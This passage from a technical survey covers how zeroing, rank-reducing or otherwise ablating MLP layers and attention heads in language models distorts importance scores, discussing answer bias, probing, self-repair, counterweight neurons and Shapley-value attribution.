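Zeroing the MLP in the example corrects 75 answers and spoils 50, a net gain of 25, even though the model needed the MLP to get those 50 questions right. The correct answer is yes for every corrected question and no for every spoiled one. Random damage would normally correct and spoil some of each, so this one-sided pattern is a strong sign of answer bias.

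The counts do not prove that the MLP carries information, though. Imagine another MLP that adds −1.5 to every margin and does nothing else. The intact model again scores 68.75%, and zeroing this MLP corrects the same 75 answers and spoils the same 50. It had "helped" with those 50 only by pushing everything towards "no". Other measurements do separate the two MLPs:

| Measurement | MLP with information and bias | MLP with bias only |
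|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, intact | 68.75% | 68.75% |
| Accuracy, zeroed | 75% | 75% |
| Accuracy, mean ablation | 56.25% | 68.75% |
| Accuracy, intact with the best threshold | 100% | 75% |
| Average margin of the correct answer, intact | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Average margin of the correct answer, zeroed | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The test has equal numbers of yes and no items, so a constant push towards "no" raises the correct answer's margin on no items as much as it lowers it on yes items. The push cancels out in the average margin, which leaves only the effect of the layer's information.

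An experimenter who has saved the margins can do every check here except mean ablation without running the model again. The experimenter should choose the threshold using one half of the questions and compute the score on the other half, as when picking the most harmful layer.

### Do real models lean towards one answer?

*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) finds that many current instruction-tuned and reasoning models lean strongly towards one answer, some towards "yes" and others towards "no". Averaging a model's accuracy on "yes" items and "no" items can hide this bias, so the benchmark uses the lower of the two accuracies. That score would expose the bias in the worked example, but it would also make the MLP look worse than ordinary accuracy does, because the score rises from 37.5% to 75% when the MLP is zeroed.

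The wording of the question matters too. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) compared neutral questions, which had options labelled A and B, to yes-or-no versions of the same questions. In English, the yes-or-no wording increased the number of answers equivalent to "no" by 31% to 203%, depending on the model. The effect on accuracy depended heavily on which kind of error was common under the neutral wording.

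Most models in *PragWorld* do much better on one answer than on the other. On the manual split, Qwen2.5-1.5B gets 93.5% of yes items and 28.3% of no items right, while Llama-3.2-3B gets 17.0% and 98.7%. Phi-3.5-mini, the model with seven "harmful" layers, is less lopsided, at 66% and 86%. One of those layers could therefore carry useful information while also pushing the model towards "no", like the MLP in the worked example.

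These scores do not show that a harmful layer pushes the model towards "no". The yes items may be harder, and any push may come from attention or from many layers together. Phi-3.5-mini also leans towards "yes" on the synthetic split, so a constant push towards "no" cannot be the whole explanation. Measuring accuracy separately on yes and no items after each ablation would help test for bias. If zeroing a harmful layer raised one and lowered the other, bias would be a better explanation than the shortcuts the researchers suggest.

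In *UniBias*, Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2024) give direct evidence that MLPs can push a model towards one answer whatever the input. They took the fixed vectors that individual neurons add to the residual stream in Llama 2 7B and multiplied each by the output matrix to see which label words it favoured. They then added up the results for the vectors most relevant to the labels. This calculation uses no input text, yet the total was higher for "positive" than for "negative", and the model also chose "positive" more often when it classified reviews. Both gaps were larger with the labels "good" and "bad", and both reversed with "satisfied" and "disappointed".

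Zhou and colleagues then removed neurons whose vectors strongly affect the label words and favour some labels over others, and whose activation is nearly the same on every input. They measured the last condition with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of a neuron's activation across inputs divided by its mean. The method is close to the opposite of mean ablation, because it removes a nearly constant contribution and keeps the parts of the MLP that respond to the question. It improved accuracy across 12 datasets, but it also removed biased attention heads, so the gain can't be attributed to the MLP neurons alone.

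### Removing part of an MLP's weights

An MLP may also store right and wrong answers side by side. Sharma, Ash and Misra (2023), in *The Truth is in There*, tested this with a method called LASER (layer-selective rank reduction), which simplifies one weight matrix and leaves the rest of the model alone. Any matrix W is a sum of simple pieces,

W = σ_1 · u_1 · v_1ᵀ + σ_2 · u_2 · v_2ᵀ + …

where u_i and v_i are vectors of length 1 and the sizes σ_i run from largest to smallest. LASER keeps the first k pieces and deletes the rest. If it keeps them all, the MLP is unchanged. If it keeps none, the MLP's output is zero, apart from any bias vector. LASER is therefore a partial version of zero ablation.

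In GPT-J, simplifying an early MLP matrix raised the loss on factual questions, but simplifying one from around layer 20 on lowered it. The best single edit raised accuracy on the CounterFact dataset from 13.1% to 24.0%. The researchers chose the edit using 20% of the questions and measured accuracy on the other 80%, so a lucky choice of edit does not explain the gain. Perplexity on the model's training text rose slightly, from 4.8 to between 4.9 and 5.0, so the parts removed from the matrix had helped a little on ordinary text.

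On the questions that the edit corrected, the intact model had mostly answered with common words such as "the" or "of". When the researchers kept only the small components that LASER deletes, the model gave either common words or wrong answers of the right type. They suggest that the large and small components push the model toward different answers, and that it outputs a common word when the two conflict. The edit mostly corrected answers about facts that appear rarely in the training text.

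Sharma and colleagues also report that the set of correct answers only grew as they deleted more of the matrix. So on CounterFact, the edit corrected some answers without spoiling others, and the deleted pieces held nothing needed for this task. Comparing the best edit with k = 0 would show whether the remaining pieces matter.

On some other tasks, the gains could come largely from answer bias:

| Model and task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Loss before | Loss after |
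|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, gender from a short biography | 70.9% | 97.5% | 3.86 | 4.20 |
| GPT-J, profession from a short biography | 75.6% | 82.1% | 4.64 | 4.91 |
| GPT-J, checking factual claims (FEVER) | 50.2% | 56.2% | 1.24 | 1.27 |
| GPT-J, multi-step questions (HotPotQA) | 19.6% | 19.5% | 3.40 | 3.39 |
| Llama 2 7B, epistemic reasoning | 44.8% | 63.4% | 0.78 | 0.73 |

Deleting part of a matrix cannot add information about a biography, so the rest of GPT-J must already have contained enough to get 97.5% right. The intact model may have had that information but applied the wrong decision threshold to it.

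The epistemic reasoning task asks whether one statement follows from another, so it has two possible answers. GPT-J and an older model, RoBERTa, both scored exactly 37.1% on it before any edit, most likely because each gave the same answer to every question. Always giving the other answer would score 62.9%, almost as much as Llama 2's 63.4% after the edit. Llama 2's gain of 18.6 points may therefore come mostly from a change in its most frequent answer. Counting how often it gave each answer before and after the edit would show whether this is the case.

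LASER originally required trying many combinations of matrix and k. *Compress to Impress* (2025) shortens the search by using gradients on 100 examples to pick promising matrices, and its top five often included the one the full search had found.

### Common words against the right answer

Chen, Bruna and Bietti (2024), in *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning*, studied a small case where they knew what the MLP had learned. They trained a two-layer transformer on sequences in which a trigger token appears several times. Half the time, the token after the trigger is a target that the model can find earlier in the same sequence. Otherwise, it is a "noise" token that is the same in every sequence.

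The full model gave the noise token a probability of about 0.5, as its training required. Without the MLP of the second layer, the model gave the target a probability of about 0.98. That MLP had learned to predict the noise, while attention found the target. On a test without noise, the MLP is plainly harmful. On text like the training data it is useful. The full model's loss there is about ln 2 = 0.69 nats, but without the MLP the noise token gets at most 0.02, so the loss is at least

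−0.5 · ln 0.98 − 0.5 · ln 0.02 ≈ 1.97 nats

Chen and colleagues found something similar in Pythia-1B. After "Madrid is located in", LASER cut the probability of "the" from 0.499 to 0.027 and raised that of "Spain" from 0.079 to 0.300. A test that scores only the next token would count this as a correction. However, the intact model continued the sentence with "the north of Spain", so it already had the fact but phrased it differently. The unedited model also produced "Spain" when the prompt was changed to "Madrid is located in the country of".

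On the school maths problems of GSM8K, the effect of LASER depended on the number of worked examples in the prompt. Accuracy before and after was as follows:

| Model | 1 example | 2 examples | 4 examples | 8 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 | 56.0% → 66.1% | 72.2% → 74.4% | 78.2% → 77.0% | 82.7% → 82.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.7% → 46.1% | 50.0% → 50.7% | 57.6% → 55.9% | 56.0% → 53.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.6% → 73.6% | 74.7% → 75.6% | 78.5% → 77.7% | 79.7% → 77.0% |

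All three models gained accuracy with one or two examples and lost accuracy with four or eight, though the changes are small apart from Phi-3's gain of 10 points. With few examples, the deleted weights may have pushed the models toward common continuations instead of the required kind of answer. With more examples, the prompt makes the task clear, so only the harm from losing those weights remains.

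### The liver-lesion experiment

In Lee's ablations of Gemma-4-12B, described earlier, the layer-20 MLP hurts in one place, while its group of layers is essential in another. Zeroing it at image tokens lowered the average loss, and only 22 of the 80 answers got worse. If each answer were equally likely to get better or worse, a split this uneven would happen about once in 10,000 times, so the effect is convincing even after correcting for the 13 ablations.

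The increase in loss from zeroing the MLPs in layers 19 to 21 together at image tokens is less certain. Zeroing them made 49 of the 80 answers less probable, and chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 6% of the time. The increase at text tokens is clear, because zeroing the same three MLPs there made all 80 answers less probable.

Together, the three MLPs contribute something the model needs at text tokens. Lee did not zero layer 20 alone at text tokens, so we don't know how much of this comes from that layer. The usual test zeroes an MLP at all positions, so if layer 20 matters at text tokens, the result could make it look useful and hide the harm it does at image tokens.

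Zeroing also helped at layers other than layer 20. Zeroing layers 28–30 at image tokens lowered the loss by 0.045, though 23 of the 80 answers got worse. Zeroing layers 40–42 raised the loss by 0.377 and made all 80 answers worse.

Each answer gives a lesion's centre and bounding box as numbers, and a lower loss means the correct numbers became more probable. It does not establish whether the predicted positions became more accurate. The model was not fine-tuned for the task, and Lee cautions against concluding that these MLPs are unused in general.

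The ablations were a side check in a study of fine-tuning. On these prompts, Lee found that gradients computed at 16-bit and 32-bit precision were almost unrelated in the lowest layers, and traced the mismatch to the MLPs of layers 19–21 at image tokens. Lee then blocked the gradient through those MLPs' outputs during fine-tuning but left the outputs in place. Over four runs, the average loss was 0.296, compared with 0.336 for ordinary fine-tuning, and 88% of predicted centres were inside the correct box, compared with 75%. An MLP's output can therefore interfere with training even if removing it after training would slightly harm the model.

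### Information that is present but not used

To check whether a harmful MLP carries information about the answer, an experimenter can train a probe, which is a small classifier that tries to read a property from a model's internal vectors. In the worked example, a probe on the MLP's output would be right every time, because the output is −1.5 on yes items and −3.5 on no items. But a successful probe only shows that the information is there. The model may not use it. (The information estimates of Naim and colleagues for TALE, which also rely on a trained classifier, have this limitation.)

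Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, test for use by removing the information and measuring the model's main task again. They train a linear probe, delete the directions it relies on, and repeat until no linear probe beats guessing the most common class. For one direction w of length 1, the deletion turns a vector h into

h′ = h − (w · h) · w

As a control, they also delete the same number of random directions. In another check, they give the model the property's true labels and retrain its last step to see whether performance recovers.

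They applied the method to BERT, a model that predicts words from the text on both sides. In the results below, BERT could see the word it had to predict, and its accuracy before any deletion was about 94%:

| Property | Probe accuracy | Always guessing the most common class | Word accuracy after deletion | Word accuracy after random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 11.4% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
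| Part of speech, fine | 89.5% | 13.2% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3% | 31.8% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 86.1% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes detected phrase boundaries well, but deleting this information raised word accuracy by 0.2 and 0.3 points. When the word was hidden from BERT, deleting the boundary information lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9% and 56.2%, slightly more than random deletion did. The same kind of information may therefore help slightly in one setting and hurt slightly in another, although differences this small could be noise. Across the six properties, probe accuracy barely correlated with importance for word prediction.

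Later papers objected that the method deletes too much. For grammatical relations, it removed 738 directions from BERT's vectors, which have only 768 coordinates, so almost any model would fail. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) shows that even in very favourable conditions, a probe also uses features other than the intended one. Deleting the probe's directions then deletes those features too.

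Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated part of the experiment in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*. With the original method, random deletion did more damage than targeted deletion for two of the three properties they tested, so that method could not show that BERT uses those two properties. They also tried two more precise methods, which delete only one direction per class. For grammatical relations, word accuracy fell to 79.5% with one method and 86.8% with the other, compared with about 94% after random deletion. BERT seems to use this information, but far less than the original drop of 87 points suggested.

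Deletion tests can also miss information that matters. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained two-layer models to close nested brackets in the right order. A probe could partly read how deeply the brackets were nested, but on harder versions of the task, deleting that information from the residual stream did not lower accuracy. Blocking attention to the matching bracket lowered accuracy by 97 points. But further experiments suggested that the deleted directions help attention find that bracket, so the unchanged accuracy did not prove that the models ignore them. These models are tiny, and larger ones may behave differently.

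### When a new threshold is not enough

In the worked example, moving the threshold recovers all the information, but real models can be harder to fix. In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) put 80 yes-or-no questions to eight models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. In each question, the stated evidence contradicts common sense, as in a fictional world where smoking prevents lung cancer. A probe recovered the evidence-based answer at least 96.9% of the time, but the models' own answers were right only 35% to 52.5% of the time.

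Platt scaling, a standard way to recalibrate the yes-or-no scores, barely helped, but Qwen2.5-7B's score rose from 0.26 to 0.99 when it had to choose between two labelled causal directions instead of answering "yes" or "no". An MLP that supplies the causal direction could therefore look useless or harmful on the yes-or-no version and essential on the other. Ding and Zhang acknowledge that the label their probe learned is partly mixed up with the format of the question, so the 96.9% may overstate what the models had computed.

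Laubrock had six open models and their post-trained versions judge whether German texts were written by a human or an AI. Probes separated the two kinds of text well, but the models' answers often ranked them in reverse, scoring human texts as more AI-like than AI texts. A bias towards one answer cannot explain this reversal, because it would shift all scores equally without changing their order, and moving the threshold cannot correct it. If an MLP contributes to such a reversal, its output may contain the right information with the wrong sign for the layers that use it.

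The most direct check for a harmful MLP would be to delete only the part of its output that a probe can use to predict the correct answer, and keep the rest. In the worked example, only the constant −2.5 would remain and accuracy would fall from 68.75% to 56.25%, showing that the model had been using the deleted information. *PragWorld* already trains classifiers on the MLP outputs of its useful layers. Training the same classifiers on the harmful layers, with the model's weights frozen, would be a first step that takes little compute.

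## How do the other layers distort the score of the one removed?

Accuracy after zero ablation reflects the total effect of removing an MLP, including the resulting changes in what later layers compute. Those changes can hide the MLP's contribution almost completely.

A toy model from McGrath and colleagues shows two ways a later component can distort the score of a removed one. The first component writes x, which is 5 in the intact model, and the later one adds f, so the output is x + f. In what they call erasure, the later component always writes −x, so the output is 0 with or without x. In what they call self-repair, it writes nothing while x is present and 5 when x is missing, so the output is always 5. Removing x changes nothing in either case, even though x supplied the whole output in the self-repair case.

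### Factual recall in a 7-billion-parameter model

They looked for both patterns in a 32-layer Chinchilla model with 7 billion parameters. The prompts were 1,209 unfinished factual statements, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". For each attention or MLP sublayer, they replaced the output at the last token with its output on 15 other prompts in turn (resample ablation). They then measured how much the logit of the model's leading answer changed and compared that change with the sublayer's direct effect.

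For most prompts and sublayers, the total effect of removing a sublayer was smaller than its direct effect on the output. This was unexpected, because removal could also break later computations and so add to the direct effect. The two measures were poorly correlated except in late layers. Early layers had large total effects but almost no direct effects.

To find out why, they remeasured the direct effect of every later sublayer after each ablation. In one example, removing the attention in layer 18 made the attention in layer 20 contribute much more to the same answer, while other attention sublayers hardly changed. They named this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grows new heads when one is cut off.

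Many of the late MLPs had been lowering the logit of the leading answer, and they lowered it less once the attention that supported that answer was gone. In the middle layers, where these responses were strongest, the extra attention and the smaller reductions from the MLPs together restored about 70% of the lost logit. At that rate, a sublayer with a direct effect of 2.0 logits would appear to have an effect of only 0.6.

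The direct effect of the attention in layer 23 explained 92% of the variance in the later layers' response to its removal. Almost all of that response came from MLPs opposing the answer less than before.

These figures are for removed attention sublayers, so they don't measure how much later layers make up for a missing MLP. They also measure the leading answer's logit, not accuracy. When a late MLP lowers the logit of a leading answer that is correct, its direct effect is harmful, but zeroing it can't raise accuracy on that prompt because the model already answers correctly. Zeroing the MLP could raise accuracy on prompts where it pushes the correct answer's logit below another answer's.

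### Normalisation and opposing neurons

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) removed single attention heads instead of whole sublayers, using text from the models' training data. They defined self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect.

Self-repair appeared in several model families, but it varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original direct effect, so removing a head that had increased the correct token's logit made that logit rise.

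Part of the repair requires no response from any later attention head or MLP. Let S be the factor by which the final normalisation divides the stream in the intact model and S′ the factor after ablation. If nothing else downstream changes, the logit changes by

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · ΔDE

where ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect. Suppose the correct token's logit is 15, the head contributes 0.2, and removing it makes S/S′ equal to 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.2 ≈ +0.10. It rises even though the head was helping.

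Zeroing is especially likely to shrink the residual stream's norm. Rushing and Nanda examined an attention head in Pythia-160M on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. The LayerNorm divisor shrank on 100% of these tokens after zero ablation, 98.75% after mean ablation and 90.66% after resample ablation.

Across many layers and models, rescaling offset about 30% of a head's direct effect. Rushing and Nanda treat this number as a rough guide, partly because they had to cap extreme values on individual tokens. Elsewhere they describe the 30% as a share of self-repair, which is a different quantity.

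Because this rescaling affects all the logits together, the margin is a better measure of damage than one token's logit. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) compared the two measures after removing the neurons and attention channels that contributed most to a prediction. In GPT-2, the measures typically disagreed in 39% of cases on whether the removal had hurt the prediction.

Rushing and Nanda traced another part of self-repair to MLP neurons that counteract earlier outputs. If a head adds x to a logit and a later neuron responds by adding −0.7x, the net contribution is 0.3x. Removing the head also removes the neuron's response, so the logit falls by 0.3x instead of x, and the 0.7x difference counts as self-repair.

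A few neurons often accounted for much of this repair. In Llama 7B, after one late head was removed, a single neuron in the last MLP made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect in more than 40% of cases. But the neurons differed between prompts. In Pythia-160M, each neuron was among the ten largest contributors to the repair on at most 16% of the tokens studied. The MLP containing these neurons nearly always supported the correct token overall, so an MLP is not harmful just because some of its neurons oppose that token.

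It is unclear why models repair themselves, since training never removes a layer. McGrath and colleagues rule out dropout as an explanation because their model was trained without it. They speculate that training may occasionally break parts of a network, which would favour robustness. Rushing and Nanda suggest that many components each reduce whatever error remains in the prediction, so a later one corrects more when an earlier one is missing. Some heads contributed less when the experimenters added the heads' own output to their input, which fits this idea. But heads that continue repeated text did not seem to be repaired.

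### Layers that partly undo the one before

Layers also often oppose each other in intact models. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured the cosine similarity between the vectors that different layers add to the stream. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. In five of seven model families (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), neighbouring layers had an average similarity of about −0.2, and some pairs reached −0.4. Layers further apart did not oppose each other on average.

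Most of the opposition comes from the MLPs, whose outputs tended to point against those of both the previous layer's MLP and the attention that came before them. Attention outputs tended to agree with one another. In OLMo 7B, this pattern began to appear about a fifth of the way through training.

Patrawala and colleagues checked that one layer was responding to the other by scaling a layer's contribution up or down before the next layer received it. The next layer's opposition to that contribution grew or shrank almost in proportion. When they removed the contribution altogether, the next layer's output sometimes pointed in the same direction as the missing vector, most strongly in early layers, which restored part of what the ablation had removed.

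Of the strongest directions in a layer's output, the next layer cancelled some almost completely and reinforced others by about half. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that a layer writes several candidate features and the next layer removes those that don't fit the context, though they did not test this directly.

An MLP may be useful mainly because it removes unwanted output from the layer before it. Zeroing the MLP would leave that output in the residual stream and lower accuracy. Zeroing both layers could do less damage than their individual scores suggest.

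Patrawala and colleagues did not find the pattern in GPT-2 or Microsoft's Phi models, so it is unlikely to explain the harmful layers that *PragWorld* reports in Phi-3.5-mini.

### Every ablation as a dose

Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair probably has no single explanation. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that it has one. They propose that later units always respond in proportion to an earlier signal, and that an ablation only changes the size of that signal.

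In one study, four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral) judged whether factual statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact asserted. In each model, one or two MLP neurons, called the core, carried 53% to 57% of the margin for the correct verdict.

Let a be a core neuron's activation on the current statement and a′ its activation on the partner. With midpoint m = (a + a′)/2 and contrast Δ = a′ − a, they set the activation to

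a(λ) = m − (λ/2) · Δ

The number λ controls how much the neuron's value is changed. At +1 the neuron keeps its normal value, at 0 it carries no information about which statement the model received, and at −1 it takes the value from the opposite statement.

Replacing a neuron's activation with a value v gives a dose of λ = 2(m − v)/Δ. Suppose the activation is 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner, so the midpoint m is 4, and Δ is −4 on the true statement and +4 on the false one. Setting the activation to zero then gives a dose of 2 × 4/(−4) = −2 on the true statement and 2 × 4/4 = +2 on the false one. Doses between −1 and +1 correspond to values between the neuron's two normal activations, so zeroing pushes the neuron past its "false" value on both statements instead of making it neutral.

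Mean ablation gives a dose of 0 on average if the reference set has equal numbers of true and false statements. But the dose for a single pair can be large when its two activations are close together, because the formula divides by their difference. It reached a magnitude of 5.1 in these experiments. Resampling from a balanced set of statements gives a dose near +1 or −1, depending on whether the replacement comes from a true or a false statement.

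#### Counterweights

Ahmad and colleagues then measured how later units responded. The units were single MLP neurons, output channels of attention heads, and similar directions in the weights, all chosen because they promote or suppress words related to truth or falsehood. A unit's contribution E is the amount by which the correct verdict's margin falls when the unit takes the activation it would have on the partner statement, with the core at the corresponding dose. A negative E means that the unit opposes the correct verdict. Within the normal range, contributions closely followed a straight line:

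E(λ) = own + γ · λ

The term "own" is the unit's contribution when the core's signal is absent, and the slope γ measures how strongly the unit responds to that signal. Of 81 units that could receive the core's output, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Sixteen of these had a positive slope and so reinforced the core, while 52 had a negative slope. Ahmad and colleagues call the units with negative slopes counterweights. This 16-to-52 split applies only to units chosen for their connection to truth words.

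One counterweight in Gemma, a neuron in layer 38, contributed about −2.1 to the margin in the intact model, summed over true and false statements. With the core's signal fully reversed, it contributed about +1.1. A straight line through these points gives

E(λ) ≈ −0.5 − 1.6 · λ

The neuron writes roughly the opposite of what the core signals. When the core correctly signals "true", the neuron pushes towards "false". When the experimenter reverses the core's signal on the same statement, the neuron pushes towards "true", the correct answer. The neuron is still following the same rule, although it may look like a backup that switched on.

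When the core is at dose 0, the contribution on the same line is −0.5. Removing the signal therefore weakens this neuron's opposition but does not turn it into support. Ahmad and colleagues show that, if responses are linear, a replacement that does not depend on the input cannot reverse the part of a unit's contribution that comes from the core. It can still shift every answer in the same direction. In the example with activations of 6 and 2, zeroing a counterweight shifts every answer towards "true", which helps on true statements and hurts on false ones.

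#### How strong is the evidence?

The straight line is evidence against a backup that switches on only after serious damage, because the response of such a backup would stay flat at first and then rise. Ahmad and colleagues fitted their lines at doses of +1, 0 and −1, then tested them at +0.5 and −0.5. The median error was 9% of a unit's range of responses. They acknowledge that other smooth curves could pass the same test. Beyond −1, most units responded less than the line predicted, so the rule is least reliable at the large doses that zeroing can produce.

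They also checked whether normalisation could explain the changes in Llama, Gemma and Qwen. Changing only the final divisor would multiply every contribution by the same positive number, so it couldn't switch a unit from opposing an answer to supporting it. In three prominent counterweights, rescaling accounted for at most 4.5% of the response. In half the cases examined, it would have moved the contribution in the opposite direction from the observed change.

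This is consistent with the 30% that Rushing and Nanda report. Ahmad and colleagues replaced the core's activation with another value, which doesn't necessarily shorten the residual stream. Removing a component usually does shorten it, and they say their limit does not apply to deletion.

The account is harder to apply to a whole MLP than to a single neuron. A neuron's activation is one number, but an MLP's output has thousands of coordinates, and later units respond to different combinations of them. Zeroing the MLP therefore changes later units' inputs by different amounts, some far outside the normal range. The main study also used only one task. According to the study, a component that did not respond in the intact model and became active only after an ablation would be a true backup, and the results do not rule one out.

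### How much opposition is normal?

Oskin measured opposing contributions in 18 models with up to 7 billion parameters, six trained for the study and twelve by other organisations. For each prediction, Oskin added up what every MLP neuron and attention channel contributed directly to the chosen token's logit. The contributions against the token were typically seven times as large as the net total. For a net total of 10 logits, the supporting contributions would add up to 80 and the opposing ones to −70.

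Much of this cancels inside individual layers. If one neuron in an MLP contributes +5 and another −4, the MLP contributes +1, and zeroing it removes only that +1. The factor of seven is therefore weak evidence of how strongly whole layers oppose each other.

Most of the opposing contributions don't seem aimed at particular answers. Oskin looked for components that specifically suppressed a rival token and found none, because the rival received no more opposition than any other token. He attributes the opposing contributions mostly to keeping the residual stream organised. The counterweights that Ahmad and colleagues describe, by contrast, respond to a specific signal, so we can't assume that most of Oskin's opposing contributions behave like them.

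Removing components again lowered the logit by less than their direct contributions. In a 12-layer model built like GPT-2, Oskin removed the 4, 16 or 64 components that contributed most to a token's logit, and the logit fell by only 42%, 50% or 47% of their combined contribution, respectively.

The same model often had more than one way to reach an answer. Oskin searched for small sets of components that could produce the chosen token when everything else at that position was zeroed. A typical set had eight components. Two searches from different starting points usually found sets that only partly overlapped, and about a fifth of the pairs shared no components.

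### When two layers can replace each other

Suppose a model answers 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly if it has layer A, layer B or both, and 50% if it has neither. Zeroing either layer alone leaves accuracy at 90%, so each scores zero on the single-layer test, even though zeroing both lowers accuracy by 40 points.

The Shapley value, from game theory, divides those 40 points between the layers. Each layer's share is the average amount it adds to accuracy across every possible order of adding the layers. Whichever of A and B is added first raises accuracy from 50% to 90%, and the other then adds nothing, so each gets (40 + 0)/2 = 20 points.

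For n layers, let v(S) be the accuracy with only the layers in set S active. The Shapley value of layer i is

φ_i = Σ_S [|S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S))

where the sum runs over all sets S that do not contain i. The values always add up to the difference between the intact model's accuracy and the accuracy with all n layers removed.

Another useful quantity is the interaction, which is the damage from removing both layers minus the damage from removing each alone. Three invented cases show how the measures differ (accuracies in per cent, scores in points):

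| Case | Neither | Only A | Only B | Both | Single-layer scores (A, B) | Shapley values (A, B) | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either layer is enough | 50 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 0, 0 | 20, 20 | +40 |
| Both layers are necessary | 50 | 50 | 50 | 90 | 40, 40 | 20, 20 | −40 |
| A helps only without B | 50 | 60 | 80 | 75 | −5, 15 | 2.5, 22.5 | +15 |

The Shapley values are the same whether either layer is enough or both are necessary, so an experimenter cannot use them to decide whether one of the layers is safe to remove. The interaction differs between the two cases. In the bottom row, zeroing A raises accuracy from 75% to 80%, so A counts as harmful under the usual test. Its Shapley value is still positive because A raises accuracy when B is zeroed.

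### Removing layers together

Backup heads in GPT-2 small are an example of redundancy. On sentences like the one about Mary, John and the store, Gong and colleagues found that removing the three heads that normally supply the correct name changed the margin, originally 2.57, by only 0.28. Removing those three heads along with eight known backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the individual removals added together.

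To find such backups, they measured each head's effect before and after removing the three main heads, then ranked the heads by how much the effect grew. A known backup outranked another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. When they instead removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the 94% fell to about 40%, so the ranking depended on which heads were missing and not just on how much damage the removal did.

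Ahmad and colleagues give a different account of what these backups do in the intact model. Their intervention could reach ten heads in the same circuit. Seven followed the straight-line rule, and all seven were counterweights. They conclude that what looked like backup was opposition already present before any head was removed. Under either account, removing one head at a time will underestimate how much the main heads contribute.

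The same pairwise test would work for MLPs. A model with 32 MLPs has 496 pairs, so testing the intact model, every MLP and every pair takes 529 evaluations, or 264,500 runs with 500 questions. Noise is a bigger problem than compute, because each interaction is calculated from four accuracies and Bonferroni's correction for 496 tests lowers the significance threshold to about 0.0001. Testing pairs can also miss interactions among larger groups, such as the three Gemma-4 MLPs that mattered jointly at image tokens.

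Greedy removal, which TALE uses to look for higher accuracy, measures the remaining layers again after each deletion. When either of two layers is enough, deleting one doesn't lower accuracy, but deleting the other afterward lowers it by 40 points. The layer that looks dispensable is just the one the method happens to delete first.

Exact Shapley values are impractical to compute for a large model, because 32 MLPs give 2^32, or about 4.3 billion, combinations to test. An experimenter can estimate the values by sampling random orders of the MLPs. Sampling 100 orders would take 3,102 evaluations, or about 1.55 million model runs if each evaluation uses 500 questions.

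| Method | Evaluations for 32 MLPs | Result when either of two layers is enough | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single removal | 33 | 0 points each | Misses layers that have a substitute |
| All pairs | 529 | 0 points each, 40 together | Misses larger groups |
| Greedy removal | At most 529 | 0 points for one layer, then 40 for the other | Depends on the order of deletion |
| Exact Shapley values | About 4.3 billion | 20 points each | Does not separate redundancy from mutual dependence |

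Even with sampling, most of the weight goes to models missing many layers, because the formula gives equal total weight to every number of missing layers. For a model with 32 MLPs, only 5/32 of the weight, about 16%, goes to cases where four or fewer of the other MLPs are missing. The rest goes to models so damaged that many would answer at random.

### Shapley values for attention and MLPs

Zhang, Dong and Kawaguchi (2024), in *Investigating Layer Importance in Large Language Models*, estimated Shapley values for attention and MLP sublayers separately. They tested Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B, a mixture-of-experts model, on six sets of reading, science and common-sense questions. To save computation, they removed at most four adjacent sublayers at a time. For the 64 sublayers of Llama 3 8B, their formula gives 248 combinations instead of 2^64.

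They also removed each sublayer alone. The drops below are averages over the six tasks:

| Model | Three most important sublayers | Their share of the total Shapley value | Average drop after removing one of them | Average drop after removing one of the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Attention 0, MLP 0, MLP 1 | 29.1% | 29.3% | 1.6% |
| Llama 3 70B | Attention 0, MLP 0, MLP 3 | 37.0% | 36.7% | 0.9% |
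| Mixtral 8x7B | Attention 0, experts 0, experts 1 | 37.5% | 23.5% | 1.3% |

Both methods show that a few early sublayers matter far more than the rest. The early MLPs may matter partly because zeroing them removes constant vectors. Shapley values based on the same kind of removal would have the same problem.

Adding up single-removal scores also gives a poor estimate of the sublayers' combined effect. In Llama 3 8B, three drops of 29.3% and 61 drops of 1.6% total about 186%, more than the model's entire accuracy. Many sublayers must therefore depend on one another, so the sum counts the same correct answers several times. Redundancy between sublayers would make the sum too small. Both can occur in one model, so the total shows only that dependence outweighs redundancy here.

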